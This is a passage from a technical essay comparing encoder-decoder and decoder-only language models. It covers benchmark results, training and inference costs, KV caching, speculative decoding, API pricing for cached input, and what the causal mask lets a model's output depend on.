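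The converted model also did better after fine-tuning, scoring 54.9 on the T0 set, compared with 52.1 for the decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction for the same number of extra tokens. Both scored lower than the encoder-decoder trained on span corruption from the start, which scored 60.6.

Researchers tried to turn an encoder-decoder into a decoder-only model by giving the encoder an empty input and training the decoder to predict text by itself. It learned more slowly than a model trained from scratch, and they stopped the run. This method discards the encoder, which holds about half of an encoder-decoder's weights.

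Google has since had more success in the other direction. Biao Zhang, who led the 8-billion-parameter comparison, also led the work on T5Gemma. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied the weights of Gemma 2 into both an encoder and a decoder. They removed the encoder's mask and initialized the new cross-attention with weights from the decoder's self-attention. They then trained the new model on up to 2 trillion more tokens, though it had caught up with the original after tens of billions.

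The larger model, 9B-9B, has an encoder and a decoder with 9 billion parameters each. It scored 63.1 after pretraining, against 61.7 for Gemma 2 9B, and 64.5 against 59.6 after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The smaller model, 2B-2B, scored 49.7 against 47.9 for Gemma 2 2B after pretraining, and 46.4 against 39.0 after instruction tuning. Both have about twice the parameters of the Gemma 2 models but need similar computation to run.

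Extra training could also explain the gain, so the team trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens, but its pretraining score rose only to 48.6. They also trained a version of 2B-2B that kept the causal mask in its encoder. After instruction tuning, it scored 41.7, compared with 46.4 for the standard 2B-2B. Letting the encoder read in both directions thus accounts for 4.7 of the 7.4 points that 2B-2B gained over Gemma 2 2B.

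The cause of the other 2.7 points is less clear. The team credits the encoder-decoder structure, but the converted model also has twice as many weights, and none of these controls gave a decoder-only model the same number. A 2B-2B model trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens provided a more direct comparison. It scored 47.1 after pretraining, slightly below Gemma 2 2B, and 43.9 after instruction tuning, well above it. Wang's team had found the same pattern, at least for an encoder-decoder trained with span corruption.

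The averages don't show that conversion improved some abilities and weakened others. After conversion, the pretrained 2B-2B did much better than Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics problems (41.7 against 23.7) and on questions that require reasoning over a passage (61.4 against 53.3). It did worse on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts (51.2 against 60.1). In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted the newer Gemma 3 models, and the 4-billion-parameter version shows a similar pattern. Its TriviaQA score fell from 65.7 to 53.1, while its score on the passage questions rose from 60.3 to 66.7. An encoder seems to help a model use the text it is given more than it helps the model recall facts.

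The design should therefore suit long inputs, and it mostly did better on them. After pretraining, the converted 4B model averaged 57.1 on long-context tests, against 50.7 for Gemma 3, although the conversion used inputs of at most 16,000 tokens and some of the tests ran to 128,000. After post-training the lead grew to 62.5 against 50.1, but the converted model scored lower on one of the longest tests, with 39.5 against 46.9. Gemma 3's post-training was much heavier and included reinforcement learning, so the post-training scores reflect differences in training as well as in design.

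T5Gemma 2 also merges the decoder's attention to its own text and its attention to the encoder's output into a single operation, as in a prefix model. The change reduced the number of parameters by 6.5 percent and lowered scores by about 0.3 points, which suggests that separate cross-attention is not essential to the encoder-decoder's performance.

### Encoders against decoders at equal size

Encoder-only and decoder-only models are easier to match because each has a single stack. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of them, called Ettin, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair had the same data, layers and training schedule, and differed only in the attention mask and in whether they learned to predict masked tokens or the next token.

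Each kind of model did better on the tasks it is traditionally used for, often beating larger models of the other kind. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Decoders were well ahead on most tests that involve writing or completing text. The exceptions were tests such as ARC, where the task is to choose an answer. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 on ARC and the decoder of the same size scored 33.6, even though the researchers had to make the encoder write by repeatedly filling in a blank at the end of the text.

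A less expected difference between the paired models was in their choice of pronouns. When Weller and colleagues tested them on sentences about people's occupations, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders, even though both had been trained on the same text. The test was slightly different for each, since encoders filled in a blank and decoders ranked complete sentences. Still, this is one of the few controlled hints that the training setup can affect a model's social biases as well as its abilities.

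The team trained finished models on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that for the largest models, but this conversion did not erase the differences. Converted decoders came close to real encoders at search, scoring 41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters, but barely improved on MNLI. Converted encoders generated text poorly. The largest scored 18.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 32.0 for the model trained as a decoder throughout.

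Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of conversion in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, then ran more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Every model had two-way attention during fine-tuning, so the test isolated the effect of pretraining. Masked-token prediction was generally better for classifying texts and answering questions about them. Next-token prediction was as good or better for labelling individual words, and did better on every type of task early in training.

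Combining the two objectives worked best. With total computation fixed, models trained on next-token prediction for the first quarter of training and on masked tokens for the rest outperformed models trained only on masked tokens. When extra computation was available for masked-token training, starting from an already trained decoder gave better results than starting from an already trained encoder.

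Weller and colleagues attribute the advantage of starting with next-token prediction to short training, because models learn faster at first with that objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reply that the Ettin study included few tests designed for encoders and did not vary how training time was divided. The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both groups gave converted decoders up to about 50 billion tokens of masked-token training. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, this followed 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining and made up a third of the total. In the Ettin study, it followed about 2 trillion tokens and made up less than 3 percent. A model may need to spend a substantial share of its training on an objective to become good at it.

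More recent work has not settled the dispute. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares new encoders, new decoders and an adapted pretrained decoder in English and Japanese, but it trains the new models on only 10 to 20 billion tokens. In the 2025 experiments, next-token prediction was still ahead after that much training, so a good result for decoders in the 2026 paper might not hold with longer training.

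### From 8 billion parameters to the frontier

| Study | Largest models | Held equal | Not equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 12 layers per stack | Computation | Parameters, except with shared weights | Encoder-decoder ahead after fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.8B and 11B | Computation, tokens read | Parameters, tokens scored | Decoder-only ahead at first, encoder-decoder with span corruption after fine-tuning |
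| Zhang and colleagues, scaling study | 8B and 8B | Parameters, training text | Computation, tokens scored | Decoder-only ahead at first, about level after tuning |
| Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, T5Gemma | 9B and 9B-9B | Computation to run | Parameters, length of training | Encoder-decoder slightly ahead, then clearly after tuning |
| Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, T5Gemma 2 | 4B and 4B-4B | Computation to run | Parameters, training, post-training | About level, then encoder-decoder ahead |
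| Weller and colleagues | 1B and 1B | Parameters, computation, tokens read | Tokens scored | Encoders better at classification and search, decoders at writing |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 1B and 1B | Parameters, computation, tokens read | Tokens scored | Masked-token training mostly better for representing text, a mixture best |

The largest matched comparison of models trained from scratch used 8 billion parameters for each design. Training its decoder-only model took about 8 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. T5Gemma's 9B-9B model is larger, but it started from a trained decoder-only model, so it can't show what an encoder-decoder would have learned from scratch.

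The similar scaling exponents are the best reason to expect the pattern to hold in larger models, but small errors in the exponents have larger effects at larger scales. If the true exponents differed by 0.01, a thousandfold increase in computation would change the ratio between the two designs' perplexities by 7 percent. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters cannot rule out a change of that size in either direction.

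Pretraining scores are also a weak guide to choosing between designs. Across all their models, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between scores before and after instruction tuning, mostly because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, the average correlation was only 0.42 and not statistically significant. The same-size correlation is the relevant one for a developer comparing two designs on one budget. Decoder-only models have done best right after pretraining, but a lead at that stage does little to predict which design would make the better assistant.

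Which design performs better can also depend on the training task. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that encoder-decoders beat single-stack models at equal computation when both are trained with masked diffusion.

None of these experiments reproduces the post-training of a 2026 frontier model, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning and produces long chains of thought. The scaling study limited replies to 512 tokens during tuning. When a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, most of its context is its own output, which an encoder-decoder processes under the same causal mask as a decoder-only model, so reading the prompt in both directions would probably help less. But agents also take in long documents, program files and search results, and the T5Gemma results suggest that an encoder helps most with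 such input. Finding out which effect is larger would require training an encoder-decoder as an agent, with the same reinforcement learning as the decoder-only model it is compared with.

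## What each design costs to train and to run

Companies have to weigh cost as well as quality when choosing a design, because training an encoder-decoder as an agent would be expensive and the developer would then have to serve it to millions of users. Much of the difference in cost between designs can be calculated with simple arithmetic, without training a model.

### Training signal per token

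In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Training also involves calculating how to change each parameter, which takes about 4N more. Each token the model processes in training therefore takes about 6N operations, whether or not the loss includes a prediction at that position.

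Wang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 626 tokens. Next-token prediction scored all 626, while prefix training scored only the tokens after a random cut, 313 on average. Span corruption split each sequence into about 512 input tokens and 114 target tokens, and scored only the target tokens. In the table, N is the number of parameters that each token passes through.

| Objective | Tokens scored out of 626 | Share | Operations per scored token | Tokens scored in a run of 168 billion |
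|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 626 | 100% | 6N | 168 billion |
| Prefix | 313 | 50% | 12N | 84 billion |
| Span corruption | 114 | 18% | 33N | 31 billion |

In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, Tay calls this "loss exposure" and considers span corruption to be at a huge disadvantage when computation is equal. The causal mask lets a model collect a loss for every token in a single pass. An unmasked model such as ENTP, which reprocesses all the preceding tokens for each prediction, would have to process 1 + 2 + … + 626 = 196,251 tokens to collect the same 626 losses, more than 300 times as many as a model with the mask.

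The model may not learn equally from each scored token, so counting them is an imperfect measure of how much it learns. Unscored tokens also contribute, because the model uses them to fill the gaps and training adjusts how it represents them. A gap also has text on both sides, so the model can learn how later words restrict earlier ones. But the extra context often makes a gap easier to fill, and an easy prediction has a small loss and changes the weights little.

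Two of Wang's prefix models allow a rough test because they had the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. The one trained on span corruption learned from 31 billion scored tokens and the other from 84 billion. After fine-tuning on many tasks, the span-corruption model was ahead by 2.1 points on the EleutherAI set and 1.2 on the T0 set, so in that comparison the average masked token was worth at least 2.7 ordinary ones. The decoder-only models gave the opposite result, with next-token prediction ahead by 3.3 and 1.1 points, though it had 5.5 times as many scored tokens. The objection therefore seems right for fine-tuned models that read their input in both directions, and much weaker for models with a causal mask.

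Span corruption has also worked at a larger scale. Tay notes that Flan-T5, a T5 model tuned on instructions, trained on a trillion tokens of span corruption and then 100 billion of prefix prediction. Its largest version scored above 55 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was a good score for its size at the time. Tay recommends using objectives like span corruption to supplement next-token prediction rather than replace it, partly because their unusual format makes a model awkward to prompt with examples.

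### Twice the parameters for the same computation

As T5's developers pointed out, an encoder-decoder with twice the parameters of a decoder-only model does about the same work, because each token passes through only one of its stacks. With N parameters per stack, P tokens in the prompt and R in the reply, both designs need:

2N × P + 2N × R = 2N(P + R) operations

Cross-attention adds a little to the encoder-decoder's total, about 10 percent in the models that Wang and colleagues trained.

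The extra parameters still take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, Wang's 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder needs 22 GB and the 4.8-billion-parameter decoder-only model needs 9.6 GB. While the encoder-decoder generates text, its encoder is idle but takes up memory that could hold other users' conversations. If the two designs instead have equal parameter counts, the encoder-decoder needs half the computation, which explains its higher speed in the scaling study by Zhang's team.

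Tay compares this arrangement to sparsity, where a model has more parameters than any one token uses. Decoder-only developers can get a similar effect from a mixture of experts. An encoder-decoder can also waste computation if the software gives it a fixed input length. With a length of 1,024 tokens, a 300-token prompt leaves 724 positions of padding. But an encoder can be designed more flexibly than a decoder because it never has to hide later text. It can be smaller than the decoder, or merge neighbouring positions to shorten the input. Charformer, a Google model that processes text as individual bytes, merged positions to offset the extra computation from its much longer sequences.

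### A conversation of ten turns

These calculations cover one prompt and one reply. Suppose instead that a conversation has ten turns, each adding 1,000 tokens between the message and its reply.

A causal model with a cache processes only the new tokens at each turn:

10 × 1,000 = 10,000 tokens

A model that reads the history in both directions has to process all of it again each time:

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens

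Over n equal turns, re-reading the whole conversation each turn processes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the causal model does. That is 5.5 times as many after ten turns and 50.5 times as many after a hundred. An agent can easily reach a hundred turns if every search or program run counts as one. The gap in attention is wider. Over ten turns of 1,000 tokens, each head in the causal model compares about 50 million pairs of positions, while re-reading requires up to 385 million comparisons per head.

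Other designs can avoid some of this. Encoder-decoders also keep caches, and *EL-Attention* (2021) explains that each decoder layer stores its own keys and values for the encoder's output because each layer has different weights. A developer could encode a long document once and let the decoder handle the rest of the conversation. Most of the text would then pass through the decoder's causal stack, and the encoder would be unused after encoding the document.

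A prefix model could instead treat each message as a block. Each token would attend to its whole message and to all earlier messages, but not to later ones. The keys and values of a finished message would then stay fixed, and the total would return to 10,000. But a question could no longer affect how the model processes a document from an earlier message, and that influence is one of the main attractions of reading in both directions.

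### How much memory the cache needs

A cache saves computation by using memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for its size, which multiplies the number of layers, key-value heads per layer, entries per head and tokens, with a factor of two for storing both a key and a value and another for two bytes per number. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 entries per head, one token needs:

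2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, needs about 33 GB of memory for a context of 100,000 tokens. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor of that generation, has 80 GB, so two contexts of that length would fill most of it, not counting the model itself.

The cache for Llama 3 70B would be much larger if its query heads did not share keys and values. The model has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one set. If every head had its own, the same context would need 262 GB. A hybrid version with full attention in one layer out of four would shrink the cache further, to about 8 GB plus the small fixed summaries in the other layers.

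### Why writing is slower than reading

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB. To write one token for one user, the processor has to fetch all 140 GB from memory and perform about 140 billion operations, or one operation per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) compares this ratio with what an H100 can do:

989.5 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

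If a single H100 could hold the whole model, it would take 42 milliseconds per token to fetch the weights and only 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it would use about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. In practice developers split the model across several processors, which shortens both times but keeps their ratio the same.

Reading a prompt is far more efficient than writing a response because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, using each parameter many times after fetching it once. On the same imaginary processor, reading 1,000 tokens would take about 0.14 seconds and writing 1,000 would take 42 seconds.

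Batching many users repairs most of this waste. The system writes the next token of a hundred conversations together, so one fetch of the weights serves a hundred tokens. But each conversation has its own cache, which the processor has to read separately. For the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Conversations | Tokens in each | Weights read | Caches read | Memory traffic per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
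| 1 | 1,000 | 140 GB | 0.3 GB | 140 GB |
| 100 | 1,000 | 140 GB | 33 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 GB | 33 GB | 173 GB |
| 100 | 100,000 | 140 GB | 3,277 GB | 34 GB |

Batching reduces the traffic per token about 81-fold for short conversations but only fivefold for long ones, whose hundred caches would fill the memory of 41 H100s. It doesn't shorten the wait for any one user, because each reply still takes one pass per token.

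### Speculative decoding

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes how to use idle arithmetic capacity to speed up a single reply. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The causal mask makes this single-pass check possible, just as it lets the model train on a whole text at once.

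The software checks the draft from left to right. In an example from *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the draft has five tokens, and the software accepts the first three. It rejects the fourth, discards the fifth, and draws a replacement for the fourth, so one pass of the large model has produced four tokens. If the software had accepted all five, the same pass would also have supplied a sixth.

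The test for each token keeps the output distribution the same as if the large model had written alone. Let q be the probability that the draft model gave the token and p the probability from the large model. The software always keeps the token if q is no larger than p, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so only tokens that the draft model underrated can come up. With invented probabilities for the word after "I really like":

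| Next word | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Kept from the draft | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| trains | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| tea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The draft model proposes "chocolate" too often, so the software rejects a third of those proposals. These rejections have a total probability of 0.2, and the software always replaces them with "tea". The last column therefore equals the large model's own probabilities. This holds for any two models, because min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p. A poor draft model makes the system slower but doesn't change the probabilities of its outputs.

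The speed depends on how often the drafts pass. If each token passes with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has γ tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

In the example, α is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. With five drafted tokens, each pass would yield 3.69 tokens on average, and if drafting took no time, the reply would arrive 3.69 times as fast. The large model would do 1.63 times as much arithmetic in total, since it checks six positions for every 3.69 tokens it keeps.

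Real gains are a little smaller. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of two to three times on the largest T5 model. Even a simple table of which word tends to follow which, used as the draft model, made translation 1.25 times as fast. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, with the output distribution unchanged apart from hardware rounding. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI providers, also says that speedups of two to three times are common.

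*Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) points out that the method assumes enough spare computation to check the draft in parallel. Batching uses up the same spare computation. With six positions to check per conversation, about 49 conversations would bring an H100 to 295 operations per byte of weights, and beyond that the checks take computation from other users' tokens. Diffusion language models face a similar limit because they also work on many tokens at once. Long contexts are an exception. Batching cannot reduce the memory traffic from reading each conversation's cache, but a check reads that cache only once for several tokens.

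Speculative decoding lets a model generate text without a full pass for each token. The model is still autoregressive, because speculative decoding does not change how each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

### What providers charge for cached input

The discounts for cached input are large, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. These are standard prices in dollars per million tokens, with DeepSeek's at its peak-hour rate:

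| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Fresh ÷ cached | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 20 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 20 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.32 | 0.044 | 30 | 3.96 |

Discounts on cached input have grown. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate on most earlier Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Storing a cache costs extra, as the memory calculation suggests. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to write GPT-6.2 Astra's cache for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. Google adds an hourly fee for Gemini 3.8 Flash, currently 50 cents per million tokens stored.

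If an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra takes 100 steps in half an hour and receives 1,000 new tokens at each, it sends 5.05 million input tokens in total, because each step resends the earlier ones. Without a cache, these would all be billed at the full rate, for $40.40. With a cache, the agent writes 100,000 tokens for $1.00 and reads 4.95 million for $1.98. The total of $2.98 is less than a thirteenth of the uncached price, excluding output charges.

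Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge five times as much for output as for fresh input, and DeepSeek charges three times as much. This pattern fits the hardware arithmetic, though prices also reflect profit and competition, so they are only a rough guide to costs. Anthropic also charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, and it halves the price of many models for customers who can wait for their results. Using smaller batches for the fast mode and larger ones for delayed work would produce this trade-off, but Anthropic does not explain how it achieves the difference.

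### What comes from the mask and what from engineering

| Advantage | Where it comes from | Can other designs have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A loss at every position in one pass | Causal mask | An encoder-decoder has it for the text its decoder writes |
| A cache that survives new messages | Causal mask | A prefix model can, if it reads in both directions only within each message |
| Checking a draft in one pass | Causal mask | Yes, Leviathan's team showed it on T5 |
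| Half the weights for the same computation | Single stack | Yes, in prefix models and in encoder-decoders that share weights |
| Batching | Engineering | Yes |
| Smaller caches through shared key-value heads | Engineering | Yes |
| Mature serving software and cache discounts | Engineering built around causal models | Only after similar investment |

The last advantage is the hardest to estimate. Developers have spent years refining software that stores, moves and shares causal caches, and a company that switched designs would have to rebuild part of it. No formula gives the cost of rebuilding, but that cost would favour the established design even if the alternatives were equally efficient.

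How much computation the causal mask saves depends on how people use the model. When the task is to translate a single document, a cache that survives new messages saves nothing, and an encoder-decoder with twice the parameters needs about as much computation as a decoder-only model. An agent that takes a hundred steps would process about fifty times as many tokens if it had to re-read everything at each step. The move from single questions to agents has therefore strengthened the economic case for the causal mask, even as instruction tuning has weakened the case based on quality.

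## What an output can and cannot depend on

A key-value cache works because the causal mask leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged when text is added to the end of a sequence. This property also limits what information can influence a model's next token, and therefore what the model can carry from one turn of a conversation to the next.

### Why later text never changes earlier positions

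Let h(i, ℓ) be the vector at position i after layer ℓ. This vector depends only on the model's weights and the tokens x₁ to xᵢ. We can prove this one layer at a time, from the bottom up.

- Before the first layer, h(i, 0) combines the vector for token xᵢ with a marker for position i, and no other token is involved.
- Suppose the claim holds after layer ℓ − 1. In layer ℓ, attention at position i takes its query from h(i, ℓ − 1) and its keys and values from h(j, ℓ − 1) for positions j up to i, because the mask gives all later positions a weight of zero. By assumption, those vectors depend only on tokens up to xᵢ. The feed-forward network then uses only the vector at position i, so the claim also holds after layer ℓ.

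By induction it holds for every layer, and Ewer and colleagues give a similar proof in their paper on ENTP. The model computes its prediction from the top vector at the last position, n, so

p(next token) = f(weights, x₁, …, xₙ)

A toy model shows the mask's effect. Suppose "I", "really" and "like" start as the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and each layer replaces each number with the average of all the numbers its position may use.

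| Word | Start | Masked, layer 1 | Masked, layer 2 | Unmasked, layer 2, before "like" is added | Unmasked, layer 2, after "like" is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| really | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| like | 6 | 4 | 3 | – | 4 |

With the mask, the values for "I really" are 2 and 2.5 whether or not "like" follows. Without it, adding "like" changes both.

### Memory between turns and sessions

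A model keeps no record of a conversation after it ends. To continue the conversation later, the software has to put the earlier text back into the context or reload the stored keys and values that the model computed from it. Developers can also train the model on old conversations, which changes its weights. Without one of these steps, an earlier conversation cannot affect a new session.

The same limit applies within a conversation. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that the model does not commit to an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

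Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues measured this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), using hangman and a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the clues. A model passed a game if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other candidates. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

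| Text available to the model | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | Patient, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Conversation and all earlier private reasoning | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Conversation and a short private note | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

The note was typically under 100 tokens, and the model rewrote it at every turn. Chat services normally discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so a model that had chosen a word in its reasoning no longer had that word on the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues documented this failure in the late-2025 models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

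They also offer a proof that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot keep a secret and stay consistent with it. Suppose the clues fit both "cat" and "dog", and the user guesses the letter C. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the conversation is the same either way, so the model computes the same probabilities.

The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model could break this assumption by always choosing the same word after the same text, and it could then work out the word again at every turn. Its vectors at the position where it wrote "I have thought of a word" could encode the choice, and later positions could retrieve it from the cache. The mask allows this because the word would still be a function of the text. The low scores therefore show that these models rarely commit to a word this way, but the architecture does not prevent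 it.

### Authorship, order and probability

A token has the same ID whether the model sampled it or a person typed it. Chat software adds special tokens to mark whose turn it is, but a developer can put their own reply in the assistant's turn, and the model then computes the same vectors as if it had generated those tokens itself. The model may still pick up clues to who wrote the reply from its style, or from how improbable the wording is under the model's own predictions. These clues are unreliable, and a word-for-word copy of something the model might have written contains none.

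The order of a prompt also matters. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about its termination clause, the model processes the contract without information about the question. The positions in the question can draw on every part of the contract, so the model can still find the clause, but it cannot recompute the contract's vectors to suit the question. Putting the question first avoids this problem, and so does repeating the contract after the question, since the positions in the second copy can use the question. Measuring how much either change helps requires experiments.

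The chain rule gives every sequence of tokens an exact probability, including text that the model would almost never produce. It does not directly give the probability of an answer, which a model can usually phrase in many ways. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of even one exact answer is a sum over every possible chain of thought:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(reasoning | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, reasoning)

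Nobody can add up all the terms, so developers estimate such probabilities by running the model many times.

### Rounding errors and batching

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

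The order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on how many requests it processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted in Willison (2025), identified changing server load, and therefore changing batch size, as the main reason that almost all model services give varying outputs. In this case, other people's requests affect the output through the size of the batch, not through their content.

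To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran models on two types of processor, with two or four processors and three batch sizes. They always selected the most probable token, so sampling played no part. These are the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, 32-bit | Length in tokens, BF16 | Length in tokens, 32-bit |
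|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 | 0 |

The reasoning model could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other only 2,048, which explains part of the difference in length. Rounding changes the choice of token only when two candidates are nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead, at 46.65 percent to 46.64. Once one token differs, the rest of the replies can be very different.

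Caching can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and recomputed attention in three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In FP16, another 16-bit format, every pair of outputs diverged within the 128-token limit, but no tokens changed in 32-bit arithmetic. The experiments used a custom generation program, so the rate of divergence may differ in commercial systems.

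Developers can remove the dependence on batch size by fixing the order in which numbers are added. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, with throughput reduced by about 61.5 percent, and that a later implementation lowered the reduction to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (January 2026) still described deterministic generation as used mostly for debugging and verification. Since then, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has described a version with negligible overhead when generating text, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured 4 to 17 percent more time per token than with standard settings.

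### Expert routing

A mixture of experts can create a larger exception, depending on how it assigns tokens to experts. The usual method chooses each token's experts from that token's vector alone, and *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes that this is compatible with generating text from left to right. In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens it scores highest, so a later token can take an earlier one's place. The earlier token's vector then depends on text that comes after it, even though the attention layers have a causal mask.

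*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that this could leak more than 50 bits of information per token in a model with nine such layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so the leak could in theory reveal three future tokens. Training experiments suggest that models use the leaked information. When a model with 2 billion parameters assigned tokens in groups of 512, its loss fell abnormally, and shuffling the tokens among groups removed the drop. The low loss was misleading because future tokens don't exist yet when the model generates text.

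Developers can instead have experts choose among tokens from different conversations. This preserves the order within each conversation, but the content of one user's request can then affect another user's output. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) cites privacy and safety concerns about such routing, and proposes comparing each token's score with a fixed threshold so that tokens don't compete when the model is in use.

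### Tools, memory files and edited contexts

Tool results and memory files affect the output only as part of the model's context. They can still make it depend on things the user may not know about, such as a web page that changed overnight. Providers can also add hidden instructions or remove old reasoning, so the visible conversation may be only part of the text that determines the reply.

If the software deletes "really" from "I really like chocolate" in the middle of a context, the cached vectors for "like" and "chocolate" still reflect the deleted word. Unless the software recomputes everything after the deletion, that word can continue to influence the output.

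### How training prepares a model for later tokens

The causal mask is sometimes taken to mean that a model works only on the very next token. But training also shapes the vectors at each position to help with later predictions. Let L be the total loss on a text, ℓₜ the loss on the prediction made at position t, and hᵢ a vector at position i below the top layer. Later positions can draw on hᵢ through attention, so the gradient, which tells the training program how a change in hᵢ would affect the loss, is

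∂L/∂hᵢ = Σ ∂ℓₜ/∂hᵢ, summed over all t from i to the end

When the model makes predictions, information flows from earlier positions to later ones, but during training the signal also flows back from later positions to earlier ones. In "really like chocolate", the model can therefore learn to compute something at "really" that doesn't help predict "like" but helps predict "chocolate" one step later. Whether large models plan ahead in this way has to be tested by experiment.

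In another sense, pretraining is short-sighted. The text is already written, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next. The model can lower its loss by computing information that helps predict later tokens, but not by steering the text towards tokens that are easier to predict.

### Next-token prediction without a causal mask

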